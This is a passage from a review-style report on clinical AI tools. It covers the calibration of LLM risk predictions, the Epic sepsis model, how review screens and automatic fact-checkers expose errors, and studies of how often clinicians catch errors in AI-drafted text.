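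Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, used a small open LLM to estimate hospital patients' risk of death from the first 24 hours of their stay. The LLM ranked the patients by risk very well, with an AUROC of 0.926. XGBoost, fitted to up to 1,000 local patients, scored 0.902, but the difference could be due to chance. However, the LLM's average predicted risk was 31.2%, about 12 times the actual death rate of 2.6%.

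On three sets of medical questions, the same model's confidence in its answers differed from its accuracy by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points. When it predicted deaths, the average gap was 29 points. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore poor evidence of good calibration on patient risk. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found an average gap of more than 30 points for GPT-3.5, the model in Talk2Care, and less than 10 points for GPT-4o. But this improvement is in the model's confidence in exam answers, which is a different quantity from a patient's chance of dying.

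The ordering results in *MedJev* may be slightly too favorable, because Lee and colleagues had adapted their model on clinical notes from the same collection of hospital records. The base model ordered risks nearly as well without that step, at 0.899, but its percentages were even further off.

*DIASENTINEL* (2026) reports a similar gap in a system that sends an LLM-based diabetes risk to a dashboard. Before correction, the average predicted risk was 21.3%, but only 6.0% of the patients developed diabetes within a year. Outside medicine, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found typical gaps of 24 points for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for a Llama model, though again the predictions often ranked cases well.

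Errors of this size matter once a clinic uses a risk threshold to decide which patients need action. *Before the Clinic* (2025) makes the general point that clinicians cannot set sensible thresholds for action if predicted risks are systematically too high or too low. If a ward reviewed everyone with a predicted risk of death above 10%, uncorrected percentages like those in *MedJev* would probably lead it to review a large share of its patients.

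Developers can make a simple correction by comparing the predictions with the outcomes of some local patients and adjusting the whole scale, which leaves the order of the predictions unchanged. With local outcomes, Lee and colleagues reduced the gap for deaths from 29 points to less than 1, and they report a gap of about 3 points with only 50 patients. But at a death rate of 2.6%, 50 patients would include only one or two deaths on average, so an unlucky sample could produce a poor correction. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* recommends at least 500 local patients when the original sample was small or the population differs, which seems safer. The correction also makes a prompted rating less appealing, because the hospital has to collect outcomes.

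A model fitted to outcomes can still be poorly calibrated. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) found that fitted models for older patients overestimated their risk of hospitalisation until the researchers corrected the models. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* compared GPT and Gemini models with two fitted models on a depression questionnaire. Both LLMs gave probabilities that were too high on average, but the fitted logistic regression overestimated by more, while XGBoost, the other fitted model, came closest.

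### Are fitted models better?

The evidence is mixed on whether LLMs order patients by risk as well as fitted models do. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) concluded that locally trained models do better. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that current LLMs gave realistic survival times for cancer patients but ordered the patients less well than a fitted model, for every cancer type and in both patient groups. On the depression questionnaire, the fitted models did slightly better, with AUROCs of about 0.84 and 0.85 against 0.82 and 0.83 for the LLMs. *ClinicRealm*, however, tested newer LLMs, including some built for step-by-step reasoning, and disputes the assumption that they generally do worse.

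Some of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of outcome. In *MedJev*, the LLM matched the fitted models on deaths but did clearly worse on emergency admissions, where XGBoost scored 0.809 and the LLM scored 0.745. LLMs are trained on a lot of medical writing, which often describes how ill patients look. But whether a hospital admits such a patient depends partly on local habits, which a model can learn only from that hospital's data.

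*CURA* (2026) says that the vast majority of studies of clinical language models focus on how well the models separate patients who have the event from those who don't, and pay little attention to calibration, which is whether the predicted percentages are right. A supplier could therefore cite a good AUROC for an LLM without having any evidence that the percentage on the screen is accurate.

Comparisons with clinicians can also mislead. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared an LLM with intensive care specialists in predicting a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. The LLM rated fewer of the patients who developed the complication as low risk, but it also rated fewer of the patients who stayed well as low risk. It therefore missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. That may be reasonable for a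 serious and treatable complication, but it does not make the LLM a better predictor.

Few studies seem to have measured whether an LLM gives the same real record the same rating twice. Many systems choose each word partly at random, so a message could be rated low on one run and moderate on the next. Developers can reduce this randomness, as Basu and colleagues did for Claude and Gemini. Even then, a small change in the wording of the prompt or the message could change the rating, as it did with some answers in the Finnish study of patient records. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatability of six recent models, but used 50 written cases rather than real records.

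### The Epic sepsis score

The best-known failure of a hospital risk score involved a fitted model that predicts sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the score in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

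Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents and related studies. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, missing sepsis in about 1,700 of the 2,552 stays where it occurred. Its positive predictive value was 12%. Of the stays with no alert, 95% were free of sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% of all stays that were.

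Part of the gap came from the definition of the outcome. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, and one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. The score also included antibiotics as an input. A clinician who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may add little to what she knows. Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

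Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the main changes. Epic trains the new version on each hospital's own data, using a clinical definition of sepsis based on infection and organ dysfunction, whereas the first version applied the same fixed weights everywhere.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of a proprietary sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%, roughly double that of the old. Staff would still have to deal with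 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A score of 30 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so a clinician who moved between them could not assume that a 30 meant the same thing at both. The accuracy figures also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, because the new version is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

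In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and that more than 100 organizations were still using the old one. Some of those have probably switched since, but a model can evidently stay in use for years after its weaknesses are published.

### Why a prediction cannot be checked like a summary

A clinician can check an AI-generated summary against its source on the day she reads it. To check a low risk prediction, she has to wait for the outcome, and one patient's outcome proves little. If a model gives ten patients a 10% risk each and one of them comes to harm, its predictions may be exactly right, including the one for the patient who was harmed. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates of harm, has to be measured across a group of patients, so clinicians can't assess it by reviewing patients one at a time.

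Treatment also makes it harder to compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose a high rating prompts Emily to phone a patient, who comes in, gets antibiotics and recovers. In the hospital's data, the correct warning looks like a false alarm, and a later model fitted to that data might underestimate the risk to similar patients who go untreated.

Alerts can also make a model appear more accurate than it is. The definition of sepsis in the 2026 validation required a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a clinician to order both, so a doubtful case is recorded as confirmed. The definition also misses patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, but they think the effect was limited because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier level and the old score had already been producing alerts.

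Basu and colleagues avoided these problems by using physicians' judgments of each message as the standard. These judgments are available immediately, and later treatment cannot change them. But comparing a model's output with these judgments shows only whether the model agrees with physicians who read the same few words and also did not know what happened to the patient.

Emily can form a second opinion by checking whether the log contains the facts behind the rating, noticing which questions the assistant missed, and considering how she would have rated the patient.

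## How a review screen is built to expose errors

Emily's screen determines what she can check. The invented summary of the woman with pneumonia contained a fabricated blood culture result and the wrong warfarin dose, and it left out the nodule in her lung. A review screen can have up to seven parts. Only one of them, the full source record, is sure to contain the evidence for all three errors, and it helps only someone who reads all of it.

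| Part of the screen | What the clinician does | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source record beside the output | Reads it and compares | Fabrications, inaccuracies and omissions | Errors in the record itself |
| Source link | Opens the passage behind a statement | Fabrications and many inaccuracies | Omissions |
| Highlights | Reads the marked passages first | An omission, if the summary lacks a marked passage | Omissions in unmarked passages |
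| Model's rationale | Checks the reasons for a rating | A false reason | Whether the rating is right |
| Edit field | Corrects the text | What she changed | Whether she read the rest |
| Sign-off | Accepts the text | Who accepted it, and when | Any error in the text |
| Automatic check | Looks at statements that another program flags | Fabrications and many inaccuracies | Omissions |

### The source record and its links

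A reviewer could find all three errors in a few minutes by comparing the summary with the patient's four notes. Hospital records are usually far longer, so tools such as Duke's Scout let the reviewer click on each statement to see the passage it is based on.

Links work best for exposing fabrications. The statement about blood cultures would have no link, or a link to a passage about something else, and the reviewer would see the problem in seconds. The warfarin error is harder to catch because software that links to the closest match could take her straight to the outdated dose in Monday's note. She would need to see the date of the passage and whether a later note mentions the same drug.

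A link cannot help the reviewer find the nodule, because the summary has no statement about it to click on. A screen could also dim the parts of the record that the summary covers, so that the reviewer can skim the rest. The omission finder that Lin and colleagues built does something similar. But the software would have to determine which parts the summary covers, and the rest of a long record could still be long.

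### How professionals checked a summary against charts

In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 16 professionals in heart rehabilitation and exercise counselling a dashboard with a year of invented data on the physical activity, sitting time, blood pressure and sleep of patients at risk of heart disease. The participants reviewed three patients using charts alone and three using charts with LLM summaries beside them, and adjusted an exercise plan for each patient.

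With the summaries, many participants stopped scanning all the charts first. They read the summary and then looked at particular charts to confirm it. One said that their eyes would be "more focused on confirming it". Readers can check a summary's claims quickly this way, because a chart shows a year's trend at a glance, but it is a poor way to find omissions, because they go to the charts related to the summary's contents.

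One participant did catch an error in a summary, which had assigned a stage of high blood pressure to a patient whose readings did not meet the cut-off. The researchers' own accuracy check might have missed this, because it compared averages with the data, and a summary can give the average blood pressure correctly but label it wrongly. They ran the check after the study, on 35 summaries generated by the same model. The median difference was 0.47%, and the mean was about 4%.

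It is harder to know what the participants left unchecked, because the researchers planted no errors and so could not count the ones participants missed. One participant said they would consider skipping the raw data when using the study's chat tool. Another said they would choose which parts to read closely based on the purpose of the appointment, which is sensible but means that unexpected findings get the least attention.

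The summaries also did not clearly save effort. Participants rated their workload at 24.5 out of 100 with summaries and 27.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. The sessions had no strict time limits, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Participants who trusted the summaries more also tended to be more confident in their plans, but the study did not test whether those plans were better.

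### Highlights and reasons

Highlights can expose an omission when they mark something the summary leaves out. If the tool highlighted the nodule in the CT report but the summary did not mention it, the reviewer would have a good reason to look again. In Talk2Care, however, the same model produces both the highlights and the summary, so both may miss the same finding.

The model's rationale for a risk rating can expose an error if one of the reasons is false. Suppose the rationale for John's low rating included "no bleeding". Emily could see from the log that the assistant never asked about bleeding, so she would know not to rely on the rating. But a rationale also gives her more text to check, and trials would need to test whether it improves decisions.

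### Editing and signing

An edit field lets the clinician correct the draft, and the software can store both versions. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), for example, uses 146,681 sets of a patient's message, an LLM's draft and the clinician's reply, collected at Stanford Health Care over about three months. When the reply matches the draft, the stored text cannot show whether the clinician checked the draft or sent it unread.

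In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, resident physicians edited summaries written by an LLM and by physicians, without knowing who had written which. They reviewed each patient's record for ten minutes and had three minutes to edit. They changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, but hospitalists who compared the edited versions found more fabrications in those the LLM had drafted.

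How much editing clinicians expect a draft to need may depend more on its tone and completeness than on its correctness. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compares replies to 51 messages. Clinicians expected drafts from two hospital-managed models to need less editing than Epic's. The drafts differed most in completeness and empathy, and less in correctness.

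Clinicians usually sign off on the text by clicking a button, which may prompt a last look but gives them no new information about the patient. The time of the click can show that someone signed a long summary seconds after opening it, but not whether someone who kept it open for five minutes was reading it.

### Automatic fact-checking

Another program can do part of the comparison. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that checks an account of a hospital stay against the patient's notes. It works in three steps:

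1. The program splits the account into sentences, or has an LLM rewrite it as atomic claims, short statements that each assert one thing. "Blood cultures were negative, and her fever resolved on levofloxacin" would become separate claims about the cultures and the fever. The program splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores the pieces in a searchable database.
2. For each claim, the program retrieves the pieces of the record that are closest to it in meaning or wording. The best versions of the system retrieved 50.
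3. An LLM reads the claim beside those pieces and labels it Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. It also writes a reason for the label.

In one example, an LLM summarized the stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split the summary into 30 claims and labelled 27 as supported. One of the other three was that staff had intubated him because his septic shock was getting worse. According to the notes, they had intubated him for a procedure, and VeriFact gave this as its reason for rejecting the claim.

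Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on records from 100 patients in an intensive care database. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the standard. For summaries written by an LLM, labels from the best versions of VeriFact matched this standard on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims. Clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of atomic claims.

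The paper's abstract suggests that VeriFact checks facts against a record better than the average clinician does. But the comparison favors the program, because VeriFact was compared with a majority vote of clinicians, while clinicians were compared with each other. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so a clinician would probably also agree with it more often than with one colleague.

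High agreement is also easier to reach when most statements are true. If the labels in the bile duct example are right, a program that approved all 30 claims would score 90% without catching any errors. Clinicians often disagreed about the doubtful statements. When at least one of the three chose Not Supported for an atomic claim from an LLM's summary, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. If one clinician disagrees with two others, one pair in three agrees, so the 34% suggests that often only one clinician objected.

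VeriFact would probably flag the fabricated blood cultures in the pneumonia summary. To check the warfarin dose, it would have to retrieve both Monday's and Thursday's notes, and the judging model would have to treat the later dose as replacing the earlier one. This could be a weak point, because putting the retrieved pieces in date order did not improve agreement, and Chung and colleagues think the judging model was insensitive to timing. They also acknowledge that VeriFact cannot find omissions, so it would miss the nodule.

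The program also treats the record as true, so an old mistake that staff have copied from note to note can support a false claim. Conversely, if Emily phoned John and added what she learned to the summary, the program could flag her correction as unsupported because the record lacks that information. Clinicians' own accounts contain a good deal of such information, and VeriFact agreed with the standard on only about 79% of statements in those accounts, even with the two negative labels combined into one.

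### Why a second model may repeat the first one's errors

Yang and colleagues suggested a second AI agent, but it would work from the same transcript as the first, so it could confirm a drug name that Alexa had transcribed incorrectly.

The model that checks a summary can also make the same mistake as the model that wrote it, even when the source is accurate. The two learn from similar text, so a misreading that is likely for one may be likely for the other. The risk is greater when one model both writes and checks. In the original VeriFact tests, the same version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, extracted the atomic claims and judged them. Using a different prompt for each task did not change what the model had learned.

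If this model misreads an abbreviation in a note, it could put the misreading into the summary and repeat it when extracting facts from that note for the database. The false claim in the summary would then match a false fact in the database. Splitting the record into its original sentences avoids this problem, though the judge could still misread the abbreviation. If a hospital multiplies the two steps' error rates to estimate how many mistakes will remain, it assumes that the steps fail independently, which may not be true here.

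Using a different model as the judge should help, but this needs testing. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) provides labels from several more judges, including Gemma and Qwen models, so other researchers can measure how far the judges' mistakes overlap. The two DeepSeek judges in the set are adapted versions of Llama, so judges with different names may still be similar models.

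In *Dossier Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records While Preserving Patient Privacy*, an LLM instead turns the claim into a database query without seeing the patient's record, and the physician can scan the rows the query returns. For the warfarin dose, she might see both prescriptions with their dates and judge for herself. The LLM could still write the wrong query, and a fact recorded only in a free-text report may not be in the table the query searches.

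### The cost of checking

All these aids take time to use, as Joshua Ohde, Lauren Rost and Joshua Overgaard of the Mayo Clinic argue in *The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content*, a perspective in *NEJM AI*. According to a colleague's summary on OncoDaily, they argue that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard, and that review adds to clinicians' mental load and shifts accountability. They call for more usable tools and shared responsibility.

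Writing is a burden too, so the useful comparison is between checking a draft and writing the text unaided. A full check has to cover omissions, which means reading the record. A clinician who writes the text herself also has to read the record, so that time is the same on both sides. Full checking therefore takes longer when:

(number of statements × time to compare each one) + time for corrections > time to compose the text

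Suppose a draft summary contains 30 statements and needs two minutes of corrections, and the clinician could write the summary herself in ten minutes after reading the record. The draft saves time only if she can check each statement against the record in less than 16 seconds on average. At 20 seconds each, checking and correcting would take 12 minutes.

The clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact were much slower. Three of them judged each of the 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that pace, one clinician would need more than 70 minutes to check 30 statements. But the VeriFact clinicians did not know the patients and had to search PDF files for the evidence, so a clinician with good source links and some knowledge of the patient should be a lot faster.

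Now suppose that writing the summary unaided takes 30 minutes, including 20 to read the record. If the clinician instead opens only the link for each statement, at 20 seconds apiece, and makes her corrections, she finishes in 12 minutes. She saves 18 minutes by not reading the full record, which would have shown her the nodule.

Short replies to patients leave less room to save time. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves, citing an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), used about 144,000 of those conversations for training and tested models on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. An LLM compared each draft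 with a clinician's reply and estimated what the clinician would have to add and delete. No clinician edited a live draft, and the study did not measure editing time.

The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Pro on the set of 100 partly synthetic messages, using a prompt that described the themes of good replies. Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that these drafts would reduce editing by 26%. About 20% of each draft matched the clinician's reply, and the matching parts covered about 43% of that reply.

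At those rates, a 100-word reply would start from a draft of about 215 words. The clinician would keep 43 of them, delete 172 and add 57, changing 229 words in total. The study's measure in effect compares this with deleting the whole draft and writing the reply from scratch, which would change 315 words. The saving is 27%, close to the published figure. But a clinician who starts without a draft has nothing to delete and writes only 100 words.

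Deleting a word is usually quicker than writing one, so the draft could still help. Suppose the clinician writes 30 words a minute and reads 200. The draft saves her from writing 43 words, which would take about 86 seconds, but reading it takes about 65. It saves her time overall only if she can decide what to delete, and delete it, in less than about 21 seconds.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, told Dartmouth that editing 75% of a message might take more effort than writing it. He guessed that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of the text. Physicians he works with say that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. These are impressions, and the researchers plan to measure editing time in future work.

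Some of the estimated editing would not correct mistakes. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, that draft reduced the estimated editing by only 24%. The measure assumes a clinician edits until the draft matches the reply she would have written. In practice, she would probably leave many harmless differences alone and save more time than estimated.

The clinician would still have to notice any questions missing from the draft. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while such questions appeared in 2% of the drafts from three small models without special prompts or training. In one example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft said the medication might require changes to her diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

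## Whether clinicians find errors in generated text

A clinician's catch rate is the share of erroneous drafts she corrects or rejects before they are used. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in drafts and checking what she sends. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians, from 13 sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore and Washington area, 18 patient messages each, with an AI-drafted reply to every message. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the erroneous drafts, and only one caught all four.

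### Four planted errors

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not identify urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Five of the 20 physicians noticed this last error.

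At least 13 physicians missed each of the four errors. The average was also about 13, so the catch rates must have been similar, at roughly a quarter to a third. Physicians were about as likely to correct a draft that could have killed a child as one with a misspelled drug name.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts unedited. About two-thirds missed the error, so roughly a quarter must have edited the draft without correcting it. A hospital that assumed every edited draft had been carefully checked would be wrong about these physicians.

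The physician who caught all four errors may have been unusually careful, or lucky. If each of the 20 physicians had an independent one-in-three chance of catching the error in each draft, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of them would catch all four.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. At least four physicians therefore called the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate. A good overall opinion was understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But physicians can't mark a tool down for errors they miss, so poor checking can produce high trust. A hospital that surveyed its staff about such a tool would learn little about how well they were checking its drafts.

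Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing many good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. That is plausible, but some might have missed the ketoacidosis even if they had written the reply themselves. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare them with physicians who had no drafts. Clinicians also let errors through without AI. *MEDEC* (2024) cites a 2020 US survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported finding a mistake, and 40% of those who did considered it serious.

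### Light editing at NYU

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, by William Small and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, measured how much residents edited summaries that had no planted errors. The study used 100 hospital stays of four to eight days from December 2023. Each stay had two summaries, one written by the patient's own physicians and one generated by a tool in the Epic record that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents, who had three minutes to edit each summary, changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the physicians'.

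Small and colleagues take the light editing as a sign that the LLM's text was better, but it could also come from poor checking, as could Providence's high acceptance rate. A resident who corrects two errors may change the same amount of text whether the draft contained two errors or ten.

The measure also counts changed characters regardless of their meaning. In the invented pneumonia summary, correcting the warfarin dose from 5 mg to 4 mg would change one character out of about 280, or less than 0.5%. Rewording a clumsy sentence would change far more characters without making the patient any safer.

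Part of the difference at NYU had little to do with accuracy, because the LLM's accounts were longer (282 words on average, against 226 for the physicians') and the same number of edits therefore made up a smaller percentage. The total number of characters changed did not differ significantly, but the residents added more to the physicians' accounts (359 characters against 197), probably because those accounts left out more of what the study's quality standard required.

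Eight hospitalists then compared the edited versions without knowing who had written the originals. They saw no difference in fabrications in 129 of 200 comparisons. They judged that the physician's version had fewer in 52, though only slightly fewer in 43 of those, and that the LLM's version had fewer in 19. The hospitalists attributed many of the LLM's fabrications to awkward wording or events in the wrong order, so some were closer to inaccuracies than to fabrications. They also rated the LLM's versions as more complete.

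The residents evidently missed some errors, but we can't tell from the study what share they caught because nobody counted the errors before the editing began. The LLM's drafts may have started with many more errors, most of which the residents removed. Small and colleagues suggest that LLM drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The ratings are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if the drafts had been worse to begin with.

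### When finding errors is the task

Reviewers find many more errors when their job is to look for them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, who planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%, and GPT-4 caught 82.7%.

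In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 2.7 errors per report when three or four were planted, and 4.2 when five to seven were. If every logged error was a planted one, the radiologists caught roughly 70% to 80% of the planted errors. They raised few false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of reports with none planted.

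*CARE*, a paper from Stanford, reports a preliminary study of 75 reviews of LLM summaries. Clinicians working without the tool found 50.4% of the omissions.

| Study | Text | Reviewers' task | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | AI-drafted replies | Edit and send replies | About 33% of erroneous drafts |
| *CARE* | LLM summaries | Review summaries | 50.4% of omissions |
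| *RadMatch* | Radiology reports | Log errors | Roughly 70–80% |
| Gertz and colleagues | Radiology reports | Find errors | 80.0–89.3% |

The difference in task probably explains much of the gap. A radiologist looking for errors reads every line with suspicion, while a physician answering messages reads a draft to see whether it is good enough to send. Radiology reports are also usually short, and a reader can often spot a spelling mistake or a switch from left to right without looking anything up. Clinicians reviewing AI output during a working day are more like Biro's physicians, since they have a patient to deal with and no particular reason to expect an error in the draft.

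### Type of error, time and seniority

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, whereas automatic checkers do not. They gave LLM judges pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with an error, and tested eight ways of asking for a verdict. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Fox works for Composo, which runs judges of this kind itself, so the result does not favor the company's product.

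The physicians' even performance may not carry over to summaries. The evidence for the blood clot and the ketoacidosis was in the patient's message, which came with the draft, so a physician needed medical knowledge to see what was missing but did not have to search for it. A reader of the pneumonia summary would have to search the record to find the missing nodule.

Catch rates for omissions also depend on who decides what counts as an omission. When two clinicians judged 250 candidate omissions from the program by Lin and colleagues, at least one of them considered 141 clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. Each clinician accepted 106 on average, so a reviewer who found every omission she considered important would find only about two-thirds of those on her colleague's list. The 50.4% in *CARE* may look worse than it is for the same reason, although the clinicians who labelled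 omissions for that project agreed with each other more often.

Review seems to work best on speech recognition errors. *For the record*, a review article on voice tools for clinical notes, cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense on the page, and the physician who dictated the note knows what she said. An LLM's errors, by contrast, usually appear in fluent sentences, and the clinician reading a summary may never have met the patient.

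None of these experiments tested the same reviewers under different time limits. Small and colleagues acknowledge that their time limits may have been too short and so left more errors in the text. In a simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft visit note, 50% longer than the NYU residents had. More time would probably help, but a lack of time can't fully explain the missed errors, because the fastest reader in Gertz's experiment needed only 25 seconds per report.

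Senior radiologists in that experiment also did better, missing 10.7% of the errors, about half the share that their less senior colleagues missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that experience reduced but did not prevent readers' errors when AI gave wrong suggestions on mammograms. Biro's participants were all practicing physicians, yet they missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. The NYU editors were residents, whose work an attending physician would normally supervise, so in practice an attending might have caught some of the errors they left.

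### What clinicians do with real drafts

In ordinary use, clinicians appear to be more selective than Biro's physicians. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies. In three studies of live use, clinicians initially used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the 17.5% study, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used more or less as written, well below the 35% to 45% in the simulation.

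A draft can go unused without anyone having checked and rejected it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system, where the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Many of those drafts probably went unused because nobody needed to reply.

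Clinicians who edit AI-drafted visit notes change the medical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed drafts from 200 real visits. Orders for tests and procedures were the most frequently edited content (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), while edits to language style were much rarer (7.2%). Some edits corrected facts, and others added specialist detail or reorganized the text. The clinicians had been at the visits, so they could check a draft against their memory as well as a transcript. But the drafts may have contained other errors that they missed, which the edits would not show.

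Clinicians' own estimates of errors in generated text vary a good deal. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners that included 141 current users of ambient AI tools, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. Forty-one percent said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. Doctors in the last group may have a very accurate tool, or may be reading too quickly to notice its errors.

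For comparison, *One note in three* found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes. That is just above the range many of the doctors gave, which could mean they catch a large share of the errors. But the doctors estimated from memory, and they may have used different products or counted different things as errors.

Asking clinicians to rate drafts as they work doesn't settle whether they find the errors, because their ratings can count only the errors they notice. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated the errors in 356 of them. The Stanford pilot of discharge summaries has the same limitation.

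### Would the results hold in a clinic?

The participants in Biro's experiment knew that no real patient could be harmed. With a real child, more than five of the 20 might have caught the ketoacidosis error. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* offers some support for this, as it found that clinicians who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal risk, and whose notes required more complex reasoning, reported putting more effort into correcting errors. A clinician may also know her own patient well enough to spot an error at once. Greater effort and familiarity with the patient would both raise catch rates above the one-third in the simulation.

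Other conditions in a clinic would lower the catch rate. Physicians in an experiment know that researchers will read their replies, and they work without interruption. In a clinic, they may be answering messages at the end of a long shift. For dangerous errors about patients whom the physician knows well, the real catch rate is probably higher than in Biro's study. For routine messages from patients the physician doesn't know, it may be no higher.

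Errors may also be rarer in practice than in the experiment, although its rate of 22% of drafts isn't wildly unrealistic. In one of the studies that Hu and colleagues review, physicians judged that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts to 100 hypothetical cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death. Two of Biro's 18 drafts, or 11%, missed an emergency. If errors are rarer still in a clinic, staff will probably catch a smaller share of them.

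Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. Fox and colleagues tried to remove facts completely from clinical notes and failed in 44% of 126 attempts, mostly because a trace of the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the edited text no longer read naturally. Natural omissions are therefore often partial. A note may leave out an examination finding but still mention it in the conclusion, so a reader never notices the gap. An experiment that plants only complete omissions probably overstates how many natural ones clinicians would catch, though a partial omission may do less harm.

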